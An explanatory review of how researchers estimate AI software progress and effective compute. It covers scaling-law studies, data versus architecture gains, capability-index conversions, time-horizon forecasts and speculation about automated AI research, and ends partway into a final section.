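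Differences between developers are larger. Microsoft's models used compute about 61 times more efficiently than those of small developers, and DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times more efficiently. Mertens and colleagues count private training methods, better datasets and larger teacher models as part of this "secret sauce". Individual models vary almost as much. After allowing for developer and release period, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times more out of its compute than one at the 10th.

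Mertens and colleagues nonetheless conclude that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier, because the compute of the best-scoring model rose about 5,000-fold, far more than the 7.5-fold from shared software. But both endpoints of that 5,000-fold increase are questionable. It starts with Llama 2 70B, at 10^23.9 FLOP, which is a low starting point because OpenAI had released the more capable GPT-4 a few months earlier. It ends with GPT-4.5, at 10^27.6 FLOP, which is a third-party estimate because OpenAI has not published a figure. At Epoch AI's long-run rate of 4.4-fold a year, frontier compute would have grown only about tenfold in the 19 months between the two models, and software and compute would have contributed similar amounts. Mertens and colleagues still found that compute was the main source of frontier progress when they repeated their analysis without the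 third-party estimates, but this doesn't confirm the factor of 5,000.

Below the frontier, however, the least compute that any major developer used to reach a score of 15 per cent (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With small developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down and distilling a larger model, so, as with DistilBERT, part of the apparent gain comes from leaving out the larger model's compute.

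### Why the estimates differ

The table converts the main results to yearly gains. Some ranges are confidence intervals, while others show the spread between model families or capability levels.

| Source | Models | Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Scaling law with release year | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2023–2025 | Slope from model families | 6× | 1× to 50× |
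| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2023–2025 | Lines through cheapest models | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2023–2025 | Least squares | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Lines through cheapest models | 16× (median), 60× (weighted average) | 2× to 200× (forecast) |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Regression with developer terms | about 3.5× | none given |

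Some of the disagreement comes from poor data. Few leading developers disclose their training compute, and even Epoch AI's "confident" estimates may be off by a factor of 3. If the estimates at the start and end of a year are both off by that much, a true 10-fold gain could appear as anything from almost no gain to a 90-fold one. Measuring over a longer period reduces the error in the annual rate, but few benchmarks last long enough to allow this.

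Developers may also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which raises scores more than general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for this by splitting recent benchmarks according to whether any leading developer has published its own results on them. Models appeared 0.12 capability units better on the benchmarks with published results, equal to less than three months of progress at the frontier. Random splits could produce a difference that large, but with only 19 benchmarks the test could easily miss a moderate effect. Mertens and colleagues found 11-fold shared progress on a set of hard mathematics problems and 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro, and suggest that some developers may have targeted mathematics. Epoch AI thinks benchmark-targeted training justifies only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because models carry over some of their skill to other tasks.

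A more basic objection concerns the use of the calendar year to stand for software quality. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the formula of Ho and colleagues gives every laboratory the same software at the same time. In reality, some laboratories are ahead of others, and they decide how much compute and data to use partly on the basis of how good their software is. Whitfill adds a term ε for how far a model's software is above or below the average for its year. In a simplified version with data only, the true relation is

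ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × (Y − Y₀) − βε

and the yearly rate of software progress is β_year/β. The usual fit leaves out ε. If laboratories with better software also use more data, the fit credits the data with the effect of the software. It then overestimates β and underestimates the rate of progress. If better software lets a laboratory compete with less data, the fit underestimates β and makes software progress look too fast.

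Both patterns are plausible. A laboratory with strong data engineering may have both the largest dataset and the best methods, while one that is already ahead may see no need for more data. Whitfill's evidence suggests overestimation. Experiments that hold the software fixed give a β of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. Dividing by the smaller number makes the growth rate about nine times too high. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the doubling time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, a gain of about 12 per cent a year.

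Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two studies could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap in β to the scale of the models in their dataset. Whitfill also ran simulations using the real dataset sizes and release dates, with the true growth rate set at 45 per cent a year. The estimated rate was 16.5 per cent when the correlation between software quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93 per cent when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed software varies between laboratories, but the simulations show that a moderate correlation could halve or double the estimate.

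A correction as large as nine is hard to reconcile with direct comparisons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 had in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU. Epoch AI used the relation between pre-training compute and scores among earlier GPT models to estimate a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year, or roughly 30-fold to 3,000-fold over five years. Growth of 12 per cent a year would have produced a gain of less than 2-fold over the same period. One pair of models isn't enough to establish the rate, and text written by larger models may have helped the newer one, but progress in this case was not close to stagnant.

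The developer terms in Mertens and colleagues' regression address part of Whitfill's objection by allowing for some developers having better software than others. But they hold that advantage constant over time, and developers still choose how much compute to give each model. Whitfill thinks the problem affects almost every observational estimate and recommends experiments that randomly assign compute or algorithms.

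Most of these methods also treat a software improvement as equally valuable at every scale of compute, an assumption that Gundlach and colleagues question.

### Post-training

Post-training is the largest gap in the evidence. There is so little public data on its compute that even studies based on benchmark scores, which reflect both pre-training and post-training, mostly count only pre-training compute. This omission matters most for recent models. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

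Researchers instead have multipliers for particular techniques. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues made rough calculations for individual post-training improvements and found that each usually helped as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the techniques behind the first reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, were equivalent to about a 10-fold increase in compute on science and mathematics tests. This is similar to the 7.2-fold gain that Ho and colleagues found for the transformer.

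These are one-off gains on selected tasks, not yearly rates. Multiplying several together would overstate progress if they improve the same answers in different ways. The multipliers also leave out the extra compute that reasoning models use for each answer, so Mertens and colleagues excluded ten such models from their main analysis. When they included these models, compute explained somewhat less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor. The only yearly rate for post-training in Epoch AI's survey of estimates is an informal estimate of 3-fold from Anthropic.

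### A current best guess

In February 2026, Ho reviewed this evidence, including the weaknesses in his own papers, for Epoch AI's newsletter. He described Whitfill's argument as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" to the 2024 study. His best guess was that software improves training efficiency about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. He added that these numbers might change from one day to the next. Epoch AI's list of its work through September 2026 includes no newer estimate of the overall rate.

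This judgement is higher than the 3-fold baseline mainly because it covers recent years and post-training. It is not a statistical average of the studies, because several use the same Epoch AI compute estimates and so share their errors. The evidence for at least a doubling each year is reasonably good, because different methods and direct comparisons between models both support it. The evidence that the rate is 10-fold rather than 5-fold or 20-fold is much weaker. Ho's interval runs from 0.3 to 1.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. Software would take about 17 years to add 5 OOMs of effective compute at the slow end, five years at his central rate and three at the fast end.

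## Why the software gain depends on scale and on data

Tenfold progress a year would give a millionfold gain in six years, roughly the time between GPT-2, from 2019, and DeepSeek-V3. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the two models don't look different enough in design to explain a gain that large. It considers two explanations. Some inventions may become more valuable as training compute grows, and much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress may be better training data.

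If an invention gains value with scale, the old and new capability curves are not parallel. Suppose that the loss above the floor is a/C^p with the old software and b/C^q with the new, where C is training compute. The old software needs m times as much compute to match the new when a/(mC)^p = b/C^q, so

m = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

If p and q are equal, the multiplier m is the same at every scale. If q is larger, m keeps growing as developers add compute, even if nobody invents anything further.

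### Retraining the old designs

Gundlach and colleagues tested this on a small language model, a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Few of the changes mattered much. Using an older optimizer raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.87, as did rescaling the numbers inside the network after each processing step instead of before it. Replacing rotary encoding, a newer way of representing each token's position in the text, raised it by a factor of 1.44. An older activation function raised it by a factor of 1.17, and older schedules for the size of the training steps by less than 1.05.

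Even these small gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues put four old components back at once. Based on the results for each component separately, the model should have needed 3.43 times as much compute, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. They suggest that an old component does worse in a modern design than it did in its original one.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. An LSTM reads a passage one token at a time, while a transformer processes all the tokens at once. At about 10^15 FLOP, the transformer was 6.28 times more efficient. They also used published estimates for three things they did not test: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, 3-fold for better datasets and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these gains together gives about 60-fold,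 far less than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

Most of the missing gain appears when the models grow. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 11 million, on budgets from about 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP. At 3 × 10^16 FLOP the transformer's advantage over the LSTM had risen to 26-fold. This multiplier grew about fourfold while compute grew 30-fold, so it is proportional to compute to the power of 0.42. The transformer's loss exponent was 0.094, so by the formula above the LSTM's was about 0.066. That small difference makes the multiplier grow 2.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. By contrast, the transformer with four old components and a transformer trained with the older optimizer had nearly the same exponent as the modern transformer.

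The other change that depends on scale is the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' way of dividing compute between model size and data to Hoffmann and colleagues' way. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain rather than measuring it. They assumed the Hoffmann formula is true and worked out how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's division instead. The waste is slight at around 10^20 FLOP and grows as training compute increases.

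| Source of gain over an LSTM | At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (2023) | At 2 × 10^23 FLOP (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the transformer | 725× | 846× |
| Rebalancing of size and data | 3.7× | nearly 10× |
| Everything else | 2.6× | about 2.5× |
| Total | 6,930× | 21,400× |

Counted in orders of magnitude, the first two rows make up 91 per cent of the 2025 total. The 2023 total is within a factor of about 3 of Ho and colleagues' estimate. (The compute figures follow Epoch AI's trend for notable models. The largest runs of 2025 used far more, over 10^26 FLOP.)

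The rebalancing figures use the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. With the corrected constants, the gain at 2 × 10^23 FLOP is about 5-fold. This correction would barely change the total but would attribute more of it to the transformer, because Gundlach and colleagues calculate the transformer's share by dividing the rebalancing gain out of the total.

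### Five orders of magnitude of extrapolation

No model in these experiments used more than about 10^18 FLOP, so the 2025 column extends the fitted lines by five orders of magnitude. The LSTM's slope is based on even less evidence. All the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the fit includes only points above 10^16, so it covers less than one order of magnitude of compute.

Small errors in the slope greatly change the estimated gain when the line is extended this far. A line through the two measured gains, 6.28-fold and 26-fold, reaches about 18,000-fold at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Lowering the exponent of 0.42 by a quarter reduces that to about 3,600-fold, and raising it by a quarter increases it to about 95,000-fold. Epoch AI adds that the degree of scale dependence might itself change with scale, in which case a straight line would not fit.

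Better training settings might also narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues cut the loss of one LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9 just by turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and hardly any have made the same effort for LSTMs. Earlier comparisons had mixed results. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a study of speech models also found a steeper slope for transformers, while a study of translation models found that different designs benefit about equally from more data. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute is fairly good, but there is little support for any particular value at the frontier.

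### Compute-dependent and compute-independent inventions

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts inventions by how their benefit changes with scale. Compute-independent inventions help about equally at low and high compute, while compute-dependent ones help a lot at high compute but do little, or even harm, at low compute.

From published results, they estimate that the transformer was worth a 20- to 50-fold increase in compute, mixture-of-experts designs 7- to 11-fold, and sparse attention, in which each token is related to only some of the earlier ones, about 5- to 7-fold. They class these three, which have the largest gains, as compute-dependent. They class rotary encoding and layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, as compute-independent, and estimate that each was worth about 1.7-fold. The individual figures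 are rough, however. The 11-fold figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with a Llama model that took 30.8 million, and the two models differ in many ways besides their use of experts.

Sanderson and colleagues also experimented on two small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each variant for 50,000 steps and measured how quickly it reached the loss of an unmodified model.

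| Change | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalization | independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

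Multi-query attention saves memory when the finished model runs, and FlashAttention speeds up attention on the chip without changing the number of operations. Both compute-dependent changes did less harm in the larger model, as the classification predicts, but neither helped. The supposedly compute-independent changes helped much less when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to show whether that decline would continue, but it doesn't fit the definition of a compute-independent change.

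Two of the numbers for the larger model are also doubtful. With sparse attention or multi-query attention, the model reached a lower loss than the unmodified version within the same number of steps, so the paper's own method should give a gain of at least 1. The experiment is better evidence that multipliers vary with scale than it is for the division into two classes.

### Better data

These experiments all hold the training text fixed. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the improvement came from changes to that text. His main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that has practically the same design and training method as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2's training data was mostly lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3's included a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble what benchmarks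 test. Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from AI developers as far as he can tell.

Millidge admits that he presents no detailed evidence. Qwen3's dataset was bigger than Llama 2's, so some of the difference may come from extra compute. High spending on data shows that developers expect it to improve models, but it doesn't measure the improvement. He proposed testing this directly by training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

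*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website in 2026, reports an experiment of this kind. It combines seven each of the public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP of training compute. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so the experiment scores each model on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute. Switching from the GPT-2 recipe to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, improved them as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

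Multiplying the two gains gives 44-fold. The experiment also tested both changes together and found a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. That is hardly more than the gain from data alone, so the separate gains overlap here too. This yearly rate is also only about half the one estimated by Ho and colleagues, whose data cover mostly larger models.

The choice of test affects the result. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 web text, probably because the tests measure knowledge of ordinary English prose. Scale may also matter, because small models have limited capacity and so benefit more from careful filtering than large models do. Many design changes served to keep very large training runs stable or affordable, and a run of 10^19 FLOP can't show that benefit. Both effects would make data look more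 important in this experiment than it is at the frontier. In a larger comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, with runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, the best dataset reportedly gave a 10-fold gain, but most common web datasets were within 3-fold of one another.

Data can't explain the gap between the transformer and the LSTM, because Gundlach and colleagues trained both on the same collection of web text. Epoch AI also notes that some studies still find very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models and synthetic data. Scale dependence doesn't fully explain the software gain either, since capabilities kept improving in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely reason for that improvement, and concludes that scale dependence and data are both important.

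Both can be right, partly because the experiments measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web text. Practice questions in the training data can raise a model's test scores a lot without making it much better at predicting web pages.

### One invention, several values

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that moving from the LSTM to an early transformer gave a 4.7-fold gain at 10^15 FLOP, a 91-fold gain at the scale of 2017 models and an 846-fold gain at 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Ho and colleagues' fit gave a single value of 7.2 for the same change. The gain from mixture-of-experts designs may also grow with compute. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant 2-fold, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the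 gain grew with compute.

The measured rate of progress then depends on the reference software. If developers trained the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more compute and invented nothing, its software multiplier would stay at 2 relative to an ordinary transformer, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it would grow by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs. A forecaster who extended the LSTM trend would count the growth of compute twice, because the formula for effective compute already includes it separately.

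Forethought works out how much difference this makes. With compute growing as it did, software efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, a doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, the same inventions would have given 155-fold, a doubling about every 13 months. In orders of magnitude, that is 2.2 instead of 4.3, and almost all of it comes from the single switch to transformers. (Gundlach and colleagues themselves mention only 20-fold at 10^18 FLOP, which is hard to reconcile with the 26-fold they measured at a smaller scale.)

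If the next inventions are like the past ones, software progress would therefore slow once compute stopped growing, though Sanderson and colleagues expect compute-independent inventions to keep improving models. For policy, this matters most to proposals to cap the size of training runs. Forethought discusses one that would set the limit at 10^24 FLOP and also restrict research, on the assumption that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If much of that fall came from growing compute, the cap would remain effective for longer than its drafters assumed, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

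Forethought also gives a reason to expect faster progress. Each new scale of compute may make a different set of inventions worthwhile, and growth from about 10^27 FLOP, roughly the present scale, to 10^32 could make many new ones possible. The past rate of progress at small scales would then be a poor guide to the future rate at large ones. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers may be an example, since it works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, and very small models rarely do. Nobody has published a measurement of how the efficiency gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

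Progress through data may depend less on growing compute. Epoch AI suggests that developers might improve models a great deal through better reinforcement learning environments alone. Filtering is more limited, because most of the text collections in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* are selections from the same archive of web pages, and repeatedly selecting the best parts of a fixed archive eventually stops helping. Further gains would have to come from new text written by experts or other models, and the experiment tested neither.

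## How effective compute relates to capability

AI systems with more effective compute are more capable by definition, because researchers calculate the software multiplier from capability. Explaining a new model's better performance by its higher effective compute is therefore circular.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shows the difficulty. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to combine many benchmarks into one score for each model, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. If physical training compute grew 4.4-fold a year throughout, two explanations fit the scores equally well. One is that an OOM of effective compute was always worth 9 points, and software progress sped up from about 1.8-fold a year to about 10-fold.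 The other is that software kept improving 3-fold a year, and the value of an OOM rose from about 7 points to about 13.

Researchers can avoid this circularity by comparing models that share their software and differ only in compute. Meta trained its three Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so their training compute is proportional to their size. In Epoch AI's table, the models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters score 115.4, 125.5 and 129.0. That is a gain of 13.6 points for a 51-fold increase in compute, or 8 points per OOM. In the older Llama 2 family, the score rises from 98.4 at 7 billion parameters to 113.6 at 70 billion, about 15 points for one OOM. These figures are imprecise, since the 90 per cent interval for the smallest Llama 3.1 model runs from 104 to 121.

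The average slope for Meta's model families in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* works out to about 9 points per OOM after conversion to the ECI scale. None of these slopes depends on an estimate of software progress, but they measure how capability rises with physical compute. Applying them to software assumes that a training method ten times as efficient helps in the same way as ten times as many operations.

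### GPT-sized jumps

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, convert Forethought's totals into jumps between generations of OpenAI's models. They equate one jump, the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 or from GPT-3 to GPT-4, with a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute. The 13 OOMs they expect from software would equal about four jumps, and the six OOMs from better chips would add two more. Making more chips would add nearly two jumps if the chips ran on energy captured on Earth, or nearly five if they ran on the sun's whole output.

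Davidson and colleagues say the conversion holds only if the recent relation between effective compute and capability continues. It also depends on how many OOMs the past jumps contained. Training compute rose about 100-fold, or 2 OOMs, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, in a little under three years. If software improved 3-fold a year over that period, it added about 1.3 OOMs, for a total close to their figure of 3. If it improved 10-fold a year, the total was nearly 5 OOMs, and 13 OOMs would amount to fewer than three such jumps.

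The original GPT-4 scores 126.2 on the capability index, and GPT-5 scores 150. At 9 points per OOM, the 24-point gap corresponds to about 2.6 OOMs. By this rough check, GPT-5 was nearly a full jump ahead of GPT-4.

### Points on the capability index

A single benchmark is a poor unit for long-range forecasts because its scores have a ceiling. Denain's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* found that scores on GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult multiple-choice science questions, rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. At that rate, a model would go from guessing among four answers to a perfect score in about six OOMs. On MATH Level 5, which consists of competition problems, the gain was about 17 points per OOM, with much more scatter. Both slopes come from comparing models of different ages, so they include the effect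 of some software progress as well as compute.

The ECI has no maximum. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Dividing this by the yearly growth of effective compute, measured in OOMs, gives the number of ECI points gained per OOM. The table does this for the low, central and high values of Anson Ho's estimate of software progress, each combined with the 4.4-fold yearly growth of physical compute.

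| Software gain a year | Growth of effective compute a year | ECI points per OOM | ECI points per 1,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.94 OOMs | 15 | 44 |
| 10-fold | 1.64 OOMs | 8.5 | 26 |
| 50-fold | 2.34 OOMs | 6 | 18 |

Using 15 points a year would raise each value by about 7 per cent, so the software rate matters far more than the exact slope of the index. If past software progress was faster, each remaining OOM is less valuable, because more OOMs went into the same observed improvement. A forecaster therefore can't combine a high estimate of how many OOMs software will add with a value per OOM that assumes slow software progress.

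The middle row's close agreement with the slopes from Meta's model families is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ho's central estimate draws partly on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which used those same families. The calculation also assumes that the training compute of the best models followed its long-run trend. If it had barely grown, as Epoch AI suggests for the year to early 2026, 10-fold software progress would imply about 14 points per OOM.

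### Time horizons

A point on an index has no obvious practical meaning. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, instead measures a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. METR's tasks are mainly in software.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates its capability scores to time horizons by fitting a line to about 60 per cent of the models that have both, and testing it on the rest. The formula is

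time horizon = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

with the horizon in minutes, and capability accounts for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Combined with the average slope of Meta's families, it implies that an OOM of compute lengthens the horizon about fourfold. A forum post, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, has a similar figure.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what would happen to this measure if compute grew more slowly. Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C times the software multiplier A:

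Y = F(A × C)

In the second, software improves through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a software growth rate proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run software grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute.

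Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. Then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

If developers devote constant shares of their research compute to training and to experiments, both C and E grow at the same rate g, and the equation becomes

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Whitfill and colleagues argue that the horizon and research compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. The horizon doubled about every seven months. Since both rates were constant, γ must have been constant too, which means that F is a power law. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the horizon.

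The result is this strong because slower compute growth also slows software progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that software improved about 3.5-fold a year. In OpenAI's data, compute grew at nearly the same rate as the horizon, which is about 3.3-fold a year if the horizon doubles every seven months. On these figures, software and compute contributed about equally to the growth of effective compute, and each tenfold increase in effective compute lengthened the horizon about threefold. If software kept its pace when compute growth halved, horizon growth would fall by only about a quarter.

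They tested the power law on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, using 30 data points over about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Most of the horizons came from benchmark scores, and METR's direct measurements of the Llama models were less careful than usual. After they gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 91 per cent of the remaining variation. The theory requires similar slopes because the two families use different software, and better software should shift the line without changing its slope.

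The gains levelled off for the largest models, perhaps partly because Meta trained its large models on no more text than its small ones. Whitfill and colleagues used the Chinchilla formula to find the least compute that would have reached each model's loss, and with those values the common slope explained 95 per cent. They don't regard the test as decisive, since it covers only two families and some flattening remains.

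The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending up to 2030, as reported in 2025, and assumes that FLOP per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. On these assumptions, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028, then more slowly. The 50 per cent horizon reaches one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend is simply extended. At 80 per cent reliability, the one-month horizon is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the period of slower growth.

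These delays depend heavily on the assumption that compute is the bottleneck in software research. Whitfill and colleagues state that this assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing the research drive ever faster progress without more chips. In an appendix, they add researchers as a second input. The main result still holds if growth in the research workforce slows along with growth in compute, but AI researchers could keep increasing in number and quality even if spending stops growing.

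More recent data also weaken the premise of a steady trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence that METR's horizons have grown faster since reasoning models appeared in 2024. If compute growth did not also speed up, either software progress or γ changed, and a constant γ no longer follows from the data. The claim that slower compute growth would slow progress could still be right, but the exact proportion is doubtful.

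### A million-fold gain in software

Developers can use better software to make models smarter, faster or cheaper to run. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes that, once AI has fully automated AI research, each tenfold increase in effective compute from software would yield three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and an improvement in quality of about 1.2 standard deviations of ability among people in a given profession.

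His median guess is 6 OOMs of software progress in the first year of full automation. He starts from 20,000 copies that think 50 times as fast as a person, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. Compounding the rates six times multiplies the number of copies by about 700, which he rounds to 1,000, and their speed by about four. It also raises their quality by 7.2 SDs. After a year, there would be 20 million copies thinking 200 times as fast as a person, each about 6 SDs above the best people. Ignoring quality, they would do as much work as 4 billion people.

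Most of these numbers are guesses. Greenblatt calls the exchange rate speculative. The starting speed of 50 is rounded down from 60, the product of four rough factors: 3 for working around the clock, 5 for raw speed, 2 for better coordination and 2 for varying the compute spent on each task.

The quality estimate has the most evidence. On five exams with a known spread of human scores, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 0.5 to 1.9 SDs, and Greenblatt estimates that the two models differ by 1 to 1.5 OOMs of effective compute. OpenAI's reasoning models improved by about 1 SD in competitive programming and mathematics from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, but the difference in compute between o1-preview and o1 is Greenblatt's guess.

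Comparisons with human brain size and AlphaGo Zero give higher values. A one-SD increase in human brain size adds about 12 per cent to volume and is associated with about 0.3 SDs of IQ. A tenfold increase in volume is about 20 such steps, which would imply 6 SDs per OOM if brain volume corresponds to training compute. Greenblatt gets 3 to 5 SDs per OOM under other assumptions about synapses and data. The training curve of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, suggests 2 to 4. He gives most weight to the language models, so these two comparisons raise his estimate only slightly above 1.

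The three gains may also be hard to get at once. With 20 training tokens per parameter, training compute rises with the square of model size. A training method that is ten times more efficient therefore lets a developer reach the old quality with a model about 3.2 times smaller, so the same hardware can run about 3.2 times as many copies. Getting three times as many copies uses up the whole gain, leaving none for speed or quality. Greenblatt's combination requires separate improvements that reduce the compute needed to run the model, which a multiplier measured on training runs doesn't include.

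### What training compute leaves out

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scores 137.6 on the ECI, and GPT-5, released about five months later, scores 150. At 8.5 points per OOM, the difference equals about 1.5 OOMs of effective compute. GPT-5 probably used less training compute, so the whole difference has to count as software. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), written before GPT-5 appeared, asked whether the returns from pre-training were nearly exhausted or GPT-4.5 had received too little good reinforcement learning.

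DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pre-trained network as DeepSeek-V3, which makes the two a cleaner comparison. They were released within a month of each other, yet R1 scores 139.7 and the original V3 scores 133.1. Reinforcement learning and longer answers added nearly 7 points without a new pre-training run.

Epoch AI finds the same pattern across the field. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Developers expanded reinforcement learning and inference compute at about the same time, so the data don't show how much each contributed.

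*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that benchmark results often depend heavily on the test set-up, including the prompt, the program around the model and the amount of inference compute. Many of the scores it combines come from outside sources that did not use the same program for every model. A better program raises a model's score without any change in training compute, so a software multiplier calculated from that score reflects the whole system, not just the model.

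Inference compute can stand in for training compute when a model uses it to reason at greater length or to try again. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 22 independent attempts give it a 90 per cent chance of solving it at least once. The developer has then used 22 times as much inference compute instead of training a better model. If the chance per attempt is 0.1 per cent, reaching 90 per cent takes about 2,300 attempts. The method also needs a way to recognise the right answer, such as a program that tests code, and real attempts are often not independent because they repeat the same mistake.

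Which option uses less compute depends on how often people use the model. Suppose a Chinchilla-sized model could match one trained with ten times the compute by writing ten times as many tokens per answer. Training the larger model takes an extra 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The larger model also needs about 3.2 times as much compute per token, but because its answers are a tenth as long, it saves 9.6 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes. These savings equal the extra training compute after about 5.5 trillion tokens, or 5.5 billion answers of 1,000 tokens. A laboratory working on one hard research problem would therefore use less compute by having the smaller model write more tokens, while a popular chatbot would justify the larger training run.

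The exchange works better on some tasks than on others. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, all of which rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Those limits may explain the difference, although only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models.

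### Beyond the measured range

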